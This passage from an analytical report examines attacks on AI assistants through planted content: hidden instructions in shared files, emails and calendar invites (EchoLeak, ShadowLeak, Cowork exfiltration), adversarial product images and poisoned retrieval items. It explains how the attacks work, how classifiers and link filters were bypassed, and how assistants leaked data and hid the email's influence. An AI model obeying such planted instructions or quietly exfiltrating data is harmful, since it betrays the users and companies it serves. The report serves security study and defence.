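The answering model would then have to receive the picture itself and follow the instructions in it. Liu and colleagues found that models were less likely to follow minor instructions in pictures than in text. The image-scaling attack by Trail of Bits, also from 2025, worked against production systems including Gemini and Vertex AI, so some Google products did follow instructions in pictures. However, the user supplied the picture directly in that attack. No one appears to have published a test in which such a picture was placed in a workplace drive and retrieved by an employee's search.

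False evidence, such as a doctored budget chart, could mislead the finance team, but it couldn't search their mail or send anything out.

### A file the user brings in

An attacker may not need access to the drive if an employee saves the file for them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office tasks, works on files in folders that the user opens to it. Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates a theft through a planted document.

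Briefly's *Anthropic's Files API exfiltration risk resurfaces in Cowork*, a news aggregator's summary, describes a case in which the user had given Cowork access to a folder containing a document with hidden instructions. The agent uploaded the largest file it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for further approval. Cowork normally limits outgoing traffic to a list of permitted sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the list, as Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

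Permission filtering doesn't help here, because the user owns the folder and is allowed to read it. The attacker doesn't control when the file arrives or which confidential files will be stored beside it. But people often save documents from outside, and a user who has just saved one is quite likely to ask the agent to work on it.

According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor used a flaw that researchers had already found in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files, although the product is meant for office work. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic was also updating Cowork's virtual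 machine, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, to restrict access to files.

PromptArmor later attacked a similar Microsoft product. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an agent that could send emails and Teams messages without approval and that acts with the user's own Microsoft permissions, so it can reach company data well beyond a single folder. PromptArmor reports a high success rate against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

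### One planted page among a thousand

GeminiJack and the Cowork attack both used documents with hidden instructions. In the closest experiment with images, Shereen and colleagues added a single altered page to each of two collections from a public benchmark. One collection has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 100 questions, each with one relevant page. The other has 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports and 52 questions, with an average of 2.5 relevant pages per question.

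Their method adjusts the pixels of the planted page $I'$ to reduce a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_R \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G, \qquad \mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{q \in Q^-} S(q, I') \;-\; \sum_{q \in Q^+} S(q, I')$$

$Q^+$ contains the questions the attacker wants to target, and $Q^-$ contains those the attacker wants to leave unaffected. The retrieval loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ falls as the page becomes more similar to the questions in $Q^+$ and less similar to those in $Q^-$. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ falls as the answering model gives the attacker's answer to questions in $Q^+$ and the correct answer to those in $Q^-$. The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_G$ balance the two losses.

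The main tests were white-box. To make a universal page, meant to rank first for any question, the attacker also had 80 percent of the benchmark's questions. Shereen and colleagues tested the page on the rest, which came to 20 questions for the smaller collection and about 10 for the larger. In most tests, the system returned only the best match, so the model saw only the planted page and the attacker needed no other pages from the collection. In a separate test, the system returned five pages, so Shereen and colleagues adapted the attack, and the attacker used 10 percent of the collection.

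The table gives the share of target questions for which the planted page ranked first. The ranges cover three answering models.

| Target of the planted page | Pages in collection | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 1,000 | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Five related questions | 1,000 | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Every question | 1,000 | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| One question | 1,538 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
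| Every question | 1,538 | 71–73% | 4–5% | 0% |

CLIP, the only retriever that a universal page reliably captured, is a poor choice for searching documents. Before any attack, it ranked a relevant page first for only 21 percent of questions in the smaller collection, compared with 67 percent for ColPali and 58 percent for GME. CLIP had 7.2 million downloads in one month of 2025, but that figure covers all its uses and doesn't show how many companies search documents with it.

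Attacks on a single question are more serious because they worked at least some of the time on the newer retrievers. However, each combination of models had only five runs, with different starting pages, so 60 percent means three successful runs. The perfect scores in the larger collection probably reflect the question chosen and are not evidence that a bigger corpus is easier to attack.

Staff would also notice a universal page quickly, because it was designed to make the assistant refuse to answer. A page aimed at one question never came up for unrelated ones, and a false answer to that question might go unnoticed for months.

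The results for the answers themselves are harder to interpret. Shereen and colleagues gave the planted page directly to the model and scored how closely its reply matched the attacker's answer, with 1 being identical. For a single question in the smaller collection, pages made for use with GME scored 0.97 or more, while those made for ColPali scored between 0.55 and 0.80. Pages made for different models still scored 0.46, even though they had failed to transfer, presumably because two answers to the same question tend to be similar. A score of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked.

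Returning five pages instead of one protected the newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, better than Shereen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that common defences, including this one, are ineffective. In their test, which used one answering model, the adapted attack still worked about half the time with CLIP, but with ColPali and GME the replies were almost nothing like the attacker's answer. The ColPali figures should be treated with some caution because they don't fit the main results. A universal page that never ranked first in the main experiment apparently produced the attacker's answer nearly every time in this test when the system returned one page.

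All three judge models also correctly classified the attacked replies as irrelevant to the question in most cases. An attacker who knew which model was the judge could fool it, but a page made to fool one judge didn't fool the others. Rewording the questions made little difference, except that with ColPali the planted page succeeded in one run out of five instead of three.

### Attacks without knowledge of the models

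The versions of *One Pic is All it Takes* differ on black-box results. All the figures here come from the latest version, the peer-reviewed fourth. Its conclusion describes black-box attacks on chosen questions as successful, but its discussion of the same results calls them ineffective.

The disagreement is mostly about one method, in which the attacker asks a commercial model to draw a suitable image. Images from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first for the target question in every run with CLIP and GME and in three runs out of five with ColPali, but they barely changed the answers. Images from GPT-5 changed the answers more but ranked first in only one or two runs out of five. Shereen and colleagues attribute the partial success to words in the images, which both the retriever and the answering model can read.

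The published example request also names the document collection and the victim's models, so the test wasn't strictly black-box. This may not have mattered much, because Gemini's images did just as well with GME even though the example names CLIP.

Knowing the retriever's embedding model helps an attacker more than knowing the answering model. An attacker who knew only the embedding model got the page ranked first for a single chosen question 76 percent of the time, while one who knew only the answering model never did. An employee planting such a page would therefore need to find out which embedding model the company uses. The administrator who set up the assistant may know this, but a technician with full access to the manuals folder probably doesn't.

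Shereen and colleagues placed their page directly in the collection, so it didn't have to pass through a connector or permission checks. They used open models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and didn't test whether the page survives JPEG compression. A disgruntled employee could far more easily change a pressure value on a genuine manual page, which requires no knowledge of the models.

### Control and traceability

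A shared drive generally stores an uploaded PDF or picture unchanged, so an attacker who can upload files controls every pixel, the file name and the surrounding text. The attacker also decides when the file appears and, through sharing, can choose whose searches it affects. Few other routes give an attacker this much control, but shared drives also keep better records than most.

Google Drive and similar services keep earlier versions of a file and record which account made each change and when. If an employee alters the boiler page, anyone with editing rights can restore the old version, and the company can use the date of the change to work out which of the assistant's answers to recheck. In Google's shared drives, the organisation owns the files, so the edit history is more useful than the owner's name for identifying the culprit. For a scanned page, the history holds two complete files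 with no marked changes, so someone has to compare them by eye to find the altered figure.

A partner's changes appear in the same history, but under an account that the company may not control. A stranger's document is harder to investigate because it stays in the stranger's own drive. The stranger can rewrite it after the attack or stop sharing it, and people with view-only access can't normally see its earlier versions. A connector that keeps a copy may preserve the evidence until its next crawl, but an assistant that reads directly from the drive may leave no copy to examine.

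These records also identify only the account that put the file in the drive. If a technician downloads a forged manual from a website and saves it to the folder in good faith, the history will show the technician's account.

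## Email messages and attachments

Email is the easiest way for a stranger to reach a particular company's assistant. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send them a message, and assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot search their users' mailboxes. The sender doesn't need an invitation to a folder or a maintainer's approval to merge a change.

A message sent to one technician usually affects only that technician's answers, so an attacker who wants to mislead the whole team has to write to everyone on it. Each extra copy gives the spam filter another chance to recognise the campaign and the staff another chance to report it. A shared mailbox, such as one for orders, is an exception because everyone who uses it may get answers based on the same message.

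A message that gets past the spam and malware filters still has to outrank the recipient's other mail. This may not be hard, because a mailbox can hold tens of thousands of messages with only a handful about a topic such as relief valves, and the forged message can be entirely about that topic.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, leak company data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of vulnerabilities. Aim made the attack public on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account.

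*EchoLeak*, a later case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), describes the email containing the attacker's instructions as "just text", with no malware attached. The only image involved was one linked in Copilot's reply, and that link carried the stolen data out, as in GeminiJack.

Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, so the attacker's email had to compete with all of these for retrieval. Only employees can use Copilot, so the attacker had to wait until one of them asked something that retrieved the email.

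Aim's researchers made this more likely by sending a long message. To explain why length helps, Ravia assumes that Copilot searches embeddings, while noting that it might not. A short email has one embedding and comes up only for questions close to it. A search system splits a long email $M$ into chunks $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and embeds each one, so the email scores as high as its best chunk:

$$S(q, M) = \max_{1 \le j \le m} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),\, E_t(c_j)\big)$$

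The researchers' email covered a range of everyday personnel matters and included the instructions with each, so questions on different subjects could match different chunks. Splitting the email into chunks therefore helped the attacker, although splitting weakened the text attacks that Nie and colleagues tested. It also lets an attacker who sends only one email put many planted items in the index.

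The researchers also considered a more technical method, altering copies of the text so that their embeddings would spread out but a language model could still interpret them. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. They couldn't plan such copies for Copilot because they didn't know its embedding model. An attacker who computes pixel changes for an unknown image retriever has the same problem.

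EchoLeak proves that the theft was possible. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, but doesn't give the number of questions or the share that retrieved it.

Several safeguards failed. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to stop injected instructions from reaching the model, but it passed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies but missed some ways of writing them. The Copilot page loaded images only from approved domains, but one of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. Copilot also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee had no sign that an outside message had influenced the answer.

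The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that matched one of the chunks, although Ravia claims that the attack didn't rely on any specific behaviour by the victim. The attacker could take only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had retrieved for the answer.

### Microsoft's fix and earlier attacks

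Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's public record describes the flaw in one sentence and lists an official fix without explaining it. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces that record.

Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. They cite no source for either change. The first change would matter a lot for planted images if "embedded images" includes pictures in an email, but the term may refer only to image links written in the text.

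Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production AI system. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment on Ravia's report of the same title, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The user had to click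 that link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove this step.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, a research agent in ChatGPT, when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with instructions the reader couldn't see, which led the agent to look up sensitive messages and send the data to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it in its logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

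### A calendar invitation

An outsider can send a calendar invitation as easily as an email. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed that an invitation could make Google's Gemini reveal the recipient's private meetings. According to The Hacker News, the attacker put instructions in the event's description, again as text. Gemini followed them when the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday. It summarised the user's meetings for a day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. Miggo says that in many company set-ups the attacker could see the new event, so the theft needed no image link or outside server.

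Getting the invitation retrieved was probably easier than getting an email retrieved. To answer a question about Tuesday, Gemini presumably reads every event on that day, so the attacker only has to choose a date, not match the user's wording. But the invitation may be more conspicuous than an old email because it occupies a slot in the victim's calendar.

Google has since fixed the flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) lists titles, descriptions, attendees and timing, but not images, as the event details that Gemini reads.

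### Instructions in real phishing emails

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the calendar attack were researchers' demonstrations, but criminals now send instructions to AI assistants too. In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the sample email, which had a password-protected attachment for the recipient, with the password in the message, and hidden text that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

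Barracuda's sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain. It also had a trusted spam confidence score, which helped it pass filters that rely on sender reputation. Reddy and Gujral had assumed that the EchoLeak email would be delivered, and the sample makes that assumption more plausible.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and said only that it could affect an assistant's summary. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino doesn't report that any assistant obeyed or that any company lost money. Arntz (2026) notes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether the hidden text reaches a model depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email.

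Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported hidden prompts in emails. The company sells protection against such emails, so some caution about the importance of the trend is reasonable, but other security companies describe similar messages. Daniel Rapp, a security executive, told IEEE Spectrum about recent attacks using emails whose formatted and plain-text versions were completely different. The recipient's mail program showed the formatted version, while the unseen plain text held instructions for an AI system.

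Some of the hidden text in phishing emails is apparently meant to make AI-based spam filters classify the messages as safe, not to influence assistants. Sublime Security, another email security company, found messages padded with invisible harmless text, in one case an entire romance novel. Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew, in *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI*, that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." Counting every email with hidden text would therefore overstate the number of attempts to influence the answers assistants give users.

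An email that reaches an assistant may still fail, as tests by the security company Permiso show. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports that Permiso used crafted emails to test three Microsoft features: summaries in Outlook, the Copilot pane in Outlook and Copilot in Teams. Teams was the most susceptible. Copilot sometimes ignored the instructions or refused to follow them, but in one successful case it searched internal information as the attacker had asked. As with Ghostcommit, the software around the model affected the results, even though Microsoft makes all three features.

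### Pictures in a mailbox

A sender could use a picture for the same purposes. At the heating company, a technician might receive an email that appears to come from the boiler manufacturer, with a "corrected" manual page attached. The email's text would name the boiler and the relief valve, so a text search could find the message, and the attached page would show the false pressure.

The sender already controls the email's text, so an image is useful only if it adds something the text can't. It may look more like evidence than a number typed by a stranger. It could also avoid some of the defences that Barracuda recommends, such as removing invisible characters and looking for wording that tries to override a model's instructions, because those defences work on text. But Liu and colleagues found minor instructions weaker in page images than in text, so a false manual page seems a better use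 of an image than a command.

Mail systems generally deliver an attachment as the sender supplied it, so the sender controls its pixels, its file name and when it arrives. The sender can't change it afterwards, which makes an email easier to investigate than a document that a stranger shares from their own drive. If the email only links to a picture, however, the sender can replace that picture on the server after the filters have checked the message.

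Planting an image in an email works only if the assistant processes pictures in mail. It is unclear whether Copilot, Gemini and similar products search inline images and image attachments together with the message, or read them only when a user opens the message or asks about the attachment. Ravia lists the mailbox among Copilot's sources but doesn't say how Copilot treats the pictures in it. It is also unclear whether anyone has demonstrated an attack through an image attachment in a searchable mailbox.

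If an assistant passes pictures to the model whenever it retrieves a message, the forged manual page could affect an answer without the technician opening the email. If the assistant reads pictures only on request, the technician would first have to take an interest in the message, and the attacker would lose the main advantage that EchoLeak had over ordinary phishing.

The way a tool prepares mail could also affect which pictures reach the model. A tool that reads only the plain-text version of an email would drop inline images but might still process attachments. A linked image would reach the model only if the tool fetched it from the sender's server.

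A company can test its own assistant by emailing an employee a picture of a made-up part number that appears nowhere in the message's text or the picture's file name. If the assistant finds the message when the employee asks about that number, it searches the contents of pictures. If it doesn't find the message, the employee can ask about the subject of the email. An answer that includes the part number would show that the assistant passes pictures along with the messages it retrieves.

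## Seller images in product catalogues

Marketplace sellers add to the corpus directly because they supply the pictures, titles and descriptions of their products. They also earn more when those products rank higher. Most attackers on the other routes want a false answer or stolen data, but a seller may only want the assistant to recommend one relief valve over another. Every statement in that answer could be true.

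Sellers can also test their images more easily than most attackers can. A seller can ask the assistant for a relief valve as any shopper would, see which one it recommends, and keep changing the photo until the answer changes. The photo can then affect every shopper whose search returns the listing, for as long as the listing stays up.

### Image rules and seller accounts

Amazon requires a listing's main image to show the product on a plain white background, without added text, logos or watermarks. It can hide a listing from search if the image breaks these rules. Secondary images can show the product in use and include text.

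Amazon's ban on text, where enforced, keeps readable instructions off the main image. An instruction would stand out less among the labels and arrows of a secondary image. Rules about backgrounds and logos don't stop a seller from changing pixels by a few brightness steps or showing a better valve than the one the buyer receives. Marketplaces commonly resize and recompress photos for display, so a seller has less control over the final pixels than someone who saves a file to a shared drive.

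Sellers are easier to identify than people who send emails. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces since 2023 to verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers, defined as those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A new account can fall below that threshold, although many marketplaces check new sellers anyway. A marketplace that catches a dishonest seller can remove the listings, close the account and withhold payments. An established business with thousands of reviews has much more to lose than someone who opened an account last week.

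Shoppers help with enforcement by returning products that don't match their photos. They are unlikely to complain about a product that does match its photo, even if the assistant chose it because of a manipulated image.

### Planted images in a question-answering test

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, ACL 2026) gives the example of a malicious seller who plants an altered product image or caption to make a shopping assistant give false recommendations. The experiments used question-answering collections, so the planted items didn't have to pass marketplace checks or compete with other sellers' prices and reviews.

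The system Ha and colleagues attacked uses shared-embedding retrieval. In some tests, a reranker then reorders the five best matches, using either the images alone or the images and captions. The answering model receives one item for questions from MultimodalQA and two for questions from WebQA. The researchers kept only the questions that both answering models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, got wrong without retrieval, which left 125 from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA.

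In the targeted attack, the attacker knows the question and plants one image with a caption. The attacker uses GPT-4 to invent a false answer and write a caption supporting it, and an image generator to draw the matching picture. An attacker who knows the retriever's internals can also adjust the pixels so that the retriever matches the picture more closely to the question. The untargeted attack is meant to spoil the answers to all questions.

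The ranges below cover both answering models and all reranking set-ups.

| Attack | Models whose internals the attacker knows | Planted items | Result on MultimodalQA | Result on WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | None | 1 per question | Attacker's answer: 22–46% | Attacker's answer: 15–20% |
| Targeted | Retriever | 1 per question | Attacker's answer: 38–57% | Attacker's answer: 19–23% |
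| Untargeted | Retriever | 5 in total | Correct answers: 9% | Correct answers: 13–15% |
| Untargeted | Retriever, reranker and answering model | 1 in total | Correct answers: 2–23% | Correct answers: 0–0.6% |
| No attack | | | Correct answers: 46–59% | Correct answers: 21–26% |

The abstract's claim of up to 56 percent success "under restricted access" refers to an attacker who knows the retriever's internals. Without that knowledge, the best result was 46.4 percent, which is still high for one planted item.

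Reranking helped the attacker who knew nothing about the models. With Qwen-VL-Chat, the attacker's answer appeared for 26.4 percent of MultimodalQA questions without reranking and 46.4 percent when the reranker also used captions. The planted image only had to reach the top five, and its caption could then lead the reranker to select it. Sellers might be able to use product descriptions in the same way if a shopping assistant reranks products by them.

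The targeted attack did much worse on WebQA. Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine item retrieved alongside the planted one helped the model recover. That explanation doesn't fit the strongest version of the attack well. With LLaVA and no reranking, the system retrieved the planted item for 99.8 percent of questions but only 10.9 percent of the genuine items. The models may instead have been poor at using retrieved material for these questions, since they answered only about a quarter correctly before the attack.

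The untargeted attack cut accuracy on WebQA from 22.7 percent to 0 percent when Qwen-VL-Chat was both the reranker and the answering model. The attacker knew the internals of all three models and computed the image from the same questions used to test it. When LLaVA reranked and Qwen-VL-Chat answered, the attack lowered accuracy on MultimodalQA by less than 5 points, so the result depends heavily on the combination of models.

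A seller would have little use for this attack, because an assistant that apologises to every shopper wouldn't help sell valves. The image also starts as random noise, so it wouldn't look like a product photo. The targeted attack is closer to what a seller might do.

In MM-PoisonRAG, targeted images computed for the retriever CLIP also worked with two related retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Shereen and colleagues found that altered document pages did not transfer in this way, but they started with a page that was irrelevant to the questions. The images in MM-PoisonRAG already show the subject of the question, which should help with any competent retriever.

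### How much the pixels matter when the seller writes the text

Ha and colleagues argue that false text alone isn't enough, so a seller who writes a false description may also need to alter the photo. When they paired their false captions with blank images, the system never retrieved the images, because it ranked them without using their captions. With the original photos, it retrieved the planted items for 43.2 percent of MultimodalQA questions, but the attacker's answer appeared only 4.8 percent of the time and accuracy didn't fall.

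Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, reached the opposite conclusion with an attack called MM-MEPA, which leaves every image unchanged and alters only the accompanying text, such as captions, tags and descriptions. They name product listings as one place where this could happen.

Their system ranks an item by both its image $I$ and its text $T$:

$$S(q, I, T) = \alpha\, \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q), E_v(I)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q), E_t(T)\big)$$

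The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the image counts. If $\alpha$ is 1, the text has no effect on the ranking, as in the first retrieval step of MM-PoisonRAG. If it is lower, an attacker can raise the score by making $T$ more similar to the question. MM-MEPA generates several false texts, discards those that fit the image poorly, and picks the one closest to the question. Edemacu and Shokri say the attacker has no knowledge of the victim's models, but measuring these similarities requires some encoder, presumably a public one.

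The highest reported success rate, 91.6 percent, was on MultimodalQA with the retriever SigLIP. Before the attack, SigLIP had found a correct item for only 15.2 percent of questions, so the planted text had little competition. With the other three retrievers, success ranged from 37 to 53 percent on MultimodalQA and from 52 to 67 percent on WebQA.

These rates are probably too high, because Edemacu and Shokri count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer appears in the planted text. On WebQA with SigLIP, the system retrieved the planted text for 11 percent of questions, yet the reported success rate was about 25 percent, so some answers must have matched the text by chance. The loss of accuracy is better evidence. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell from 59.6 to 41.3 percent on MultimodalQA and from 38.3 to 7.9 percent on WebQA.

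The different ranking methods explain why blank images failed in one study, but not why false captions beside genuine photos misled LLaVA in the other. How well the text fits the picture may explain the second result. Ha and colleagues originally wrote their captions for newly generated pictures, so a caption could describe a white dress beside a photo of a black one. MM-MEPA selects text that fits the existing photo, so the photo gives the model less evidence against the text.

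If a catalogue search uses titles and descriptions, altering a photo's pixels matters much less for getting a product retrieved, because the seller can just describe the product as what shoppers are looking for. The photo may matter more afterwards, when the assistant compares the products it has found or answers a question about their appearance.

A marketplace could check whether each photo matches its description, but a false photo can match a false description, and both studies suggest the check may not help much. Ha and colleagues set such a check to flag 5 percent of genuine items, and it caught none of the planted ones. Edemacu and Shokri found that genuine and false texts had very similar match scores.

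### What shopping agents choose

Once the search has found several products, the agent still has to pick one. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this in a mock shop with eight products on a page. They ran the test with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and modelled the probability that an agent chooses product $j$ as

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(U_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} \exp(U_k)}$$

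where $U_j$ is the product's appeal to the agent. It adds up the effects of price, rating, number of reviews, badges and position on the page, plus a constant for each product. The researchers never varied the photos, so any effect they had is part of that constant and can't be separated out.

The other effects were large. When an agent chose a product 10 percent of the time, raising its rating by 0.1 stars increased that to between 15 and 20 percent, and a badge marking it as the shop's overall pick increased it to between 20 and 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. A photo that improves a product's search position could therefore increase sales even if the agent ignores the photo when choosing.

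Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, while the most successful one added 23.6 points.

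In another test, the agents received the products as a text list without images, and position and badges still influenced their choices. If a shopping assistant gets its catalogue in this form, the seller's photo can't affect which product it picks.

Cherep and colleagues (2026) show the effect of photos more clearly in *Visual Persuasion*. They took 100 product photos from an Amazon collection and asked an image-editing model to make each one more appealing while keeping the product the same. They then improved the edits over repeated rounds, using another model's judgements as feedback. They did the same with photos of houses, hotels and job candidates.

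Nine models were shown pictures in pairs, with each pair in both orders, and chose one from each. The first edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points compared with the original, and two of the three methods for improving the edits often added another 10 to 30 points. In a separate experiment, people chose the originals about 30 percent of the time and the final versions 62 to 68 percent of the time.

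These gains are far larger than those from rewriting descriptions, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Cherep and colleagues gave the models two pictures and a task, whereas the mock shop also showed prices, ratings and reviews. A technician's shopping agent might prefer the better-lit valve if it saw only the pictures, but still buy the cheaper one from an ordinary listing.

### Nearly invisible changes to product photos

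A seller could also change a photo's pixels too slightly for shoppers to notice. By the early 2020s, before shopping agents existed, researchers had used such changes to promote products in recommender systems that rank partly by photos.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tested such changes on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In their tests, the seller controls one of five product photos on a shop page and can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The seller doesn't know where the photo will appear or which products will surround it.

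Their method, PRAC, works on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of output. If $\Psi(t, P)$ is the attention that output token $t$ gives to the seller's photo and $\Psi(t, V)$ is the attention it gives to the whole screenshot, the method tries to increase

$$\log \frac{\Psi(t, P)}{\Psi(t, V)}$$

averaged over different positions and competing products. The agent then relies mostly on that one photo when it chooses.

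Across four open models, the agents chose the seller's product 20.7 percent of the time with the original photo and 83.7 percent with the altered one. A visible instruction on the photo raised the rate to only 35.5 percent. On a mock accommodation booking site with eight listings per page, the altered photo raised the rate from 11.2 to 50.5 percent. In both tests, the seller's listing was already on the page, so it didn't have to be found through search.

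The seller needs access to the internals of the agent's model or of the open model it was built on. An image made for one model worked almost as well on three of the four fine-tuned versions that Seip and Hein tested, but had almost no effect on two proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. JPEG compression and blurring also weakened the attack substantially, although a seller who planned for compression could recover much of the loss. Asking the agent to reflect on its choice lowered the attack's success rate from 93 to 67 percent with Qwen3-VL, but by much less with the other models.

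Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, fooled large proprietary models. They altered images so that several public versions of CLIP would represent them as something else, then gave them to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one shopping example, an assistant recommended an altered picture of a luxury watch over two others because the watch looked more premium. This single example doesn't show how often a seller could succeed this way.

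Zhang and colleagues ran a more systematic test with medicine packaging. They altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, described it as safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug correctly. The researchers allowed changes of up to 32 brightness steps, four times their usual limit, because models can often read the words on a package. Products with a printed name may therefore be harder to disguise than a plain watch or valve.

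The two teams' results differ partly because they attacked different parts of the models. PRAC depends on how a particular model distributes its attention, while Zhang and colleagues changed what the picture appears to show, which different models may perceive similarly. But Seip and Hein also tried an older attack based on CLIP, and it didn't increase sales. That attack altered one small photo on a crowded page, whereas Zhang and colleagues generally gave the altered image directly to the model and chose its subject by hand. No one has settled whether Zhang and colleagues' stronger method would work on a thumbnail among competing products.

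Some other shopping experiments assume the seller knows more than an ordinary seller would. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies product images meant to make an agent buy something that doesn't meet the shopper's requirements, but assumes the seller has the screenshot used in the test or knows the page layout. The paper warns against treating this as a claim about live shops. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) alters thumbnails to associate products with general ideas of quality, which worked better than ideas specific to a picture.

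### Persuasion and deception

A product photo is deceptive when it misleads the shopper or the assistant about what is for sale. A rise in sales doesn't prove deception. The most successful product edits in *Visual Persuasion* included better lighting, attractive surroundings and people using the product, all of which sellers have long used in their photos. The human participants responded to the edits too.

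Some of the hotel edits are harder to classify because they included more luxurious furniture and textiles. Cherep and colleagues allowed these changes as long as the room remained recognisable, and they acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy. A guest who arrived to find the old furniture would probably call the photo false.

The altered watch and medicine photos deceive the assistant, even though the shopper sees an ordinary picture. PRAC is harder to classify because its photo shows the real product and need not mislead the agent about it. The attack only makes the agent give that photo too much weight. The shopper receives the product pictured and has no reason to return it, but the agent might have chosen a better or cheaper one without the attack.

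A shopping assistant could reduce the influence of styling by making photos more alike before it compares them. Cherep and colleagues had a model even out the irrelevant differences between two pictures. After three rounds, the two pictures were chosen at more similar rates, but the models choosing between them also became more likely to change their answer when the order of the pictures changed. Amazon's white-background rule for main images has some of the same effect with less effort, since it removes the attractive surroundings.

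## Images in openly edited encyclopedias

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and researchers often test attacks on collections built from it, including MultimodalQA and InfoSeek. Some researchers treat its open editing as evidence that an attacker could get items into such a collection. Other editors may undo an attacker's edit within minutes, so it affects a retrieval system only if the system copies the page before then. Changing a picture is also harder than changing text, because most of Wikipedia's pictures come from a separate site with stricter rules.

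### How a picture reaches an article

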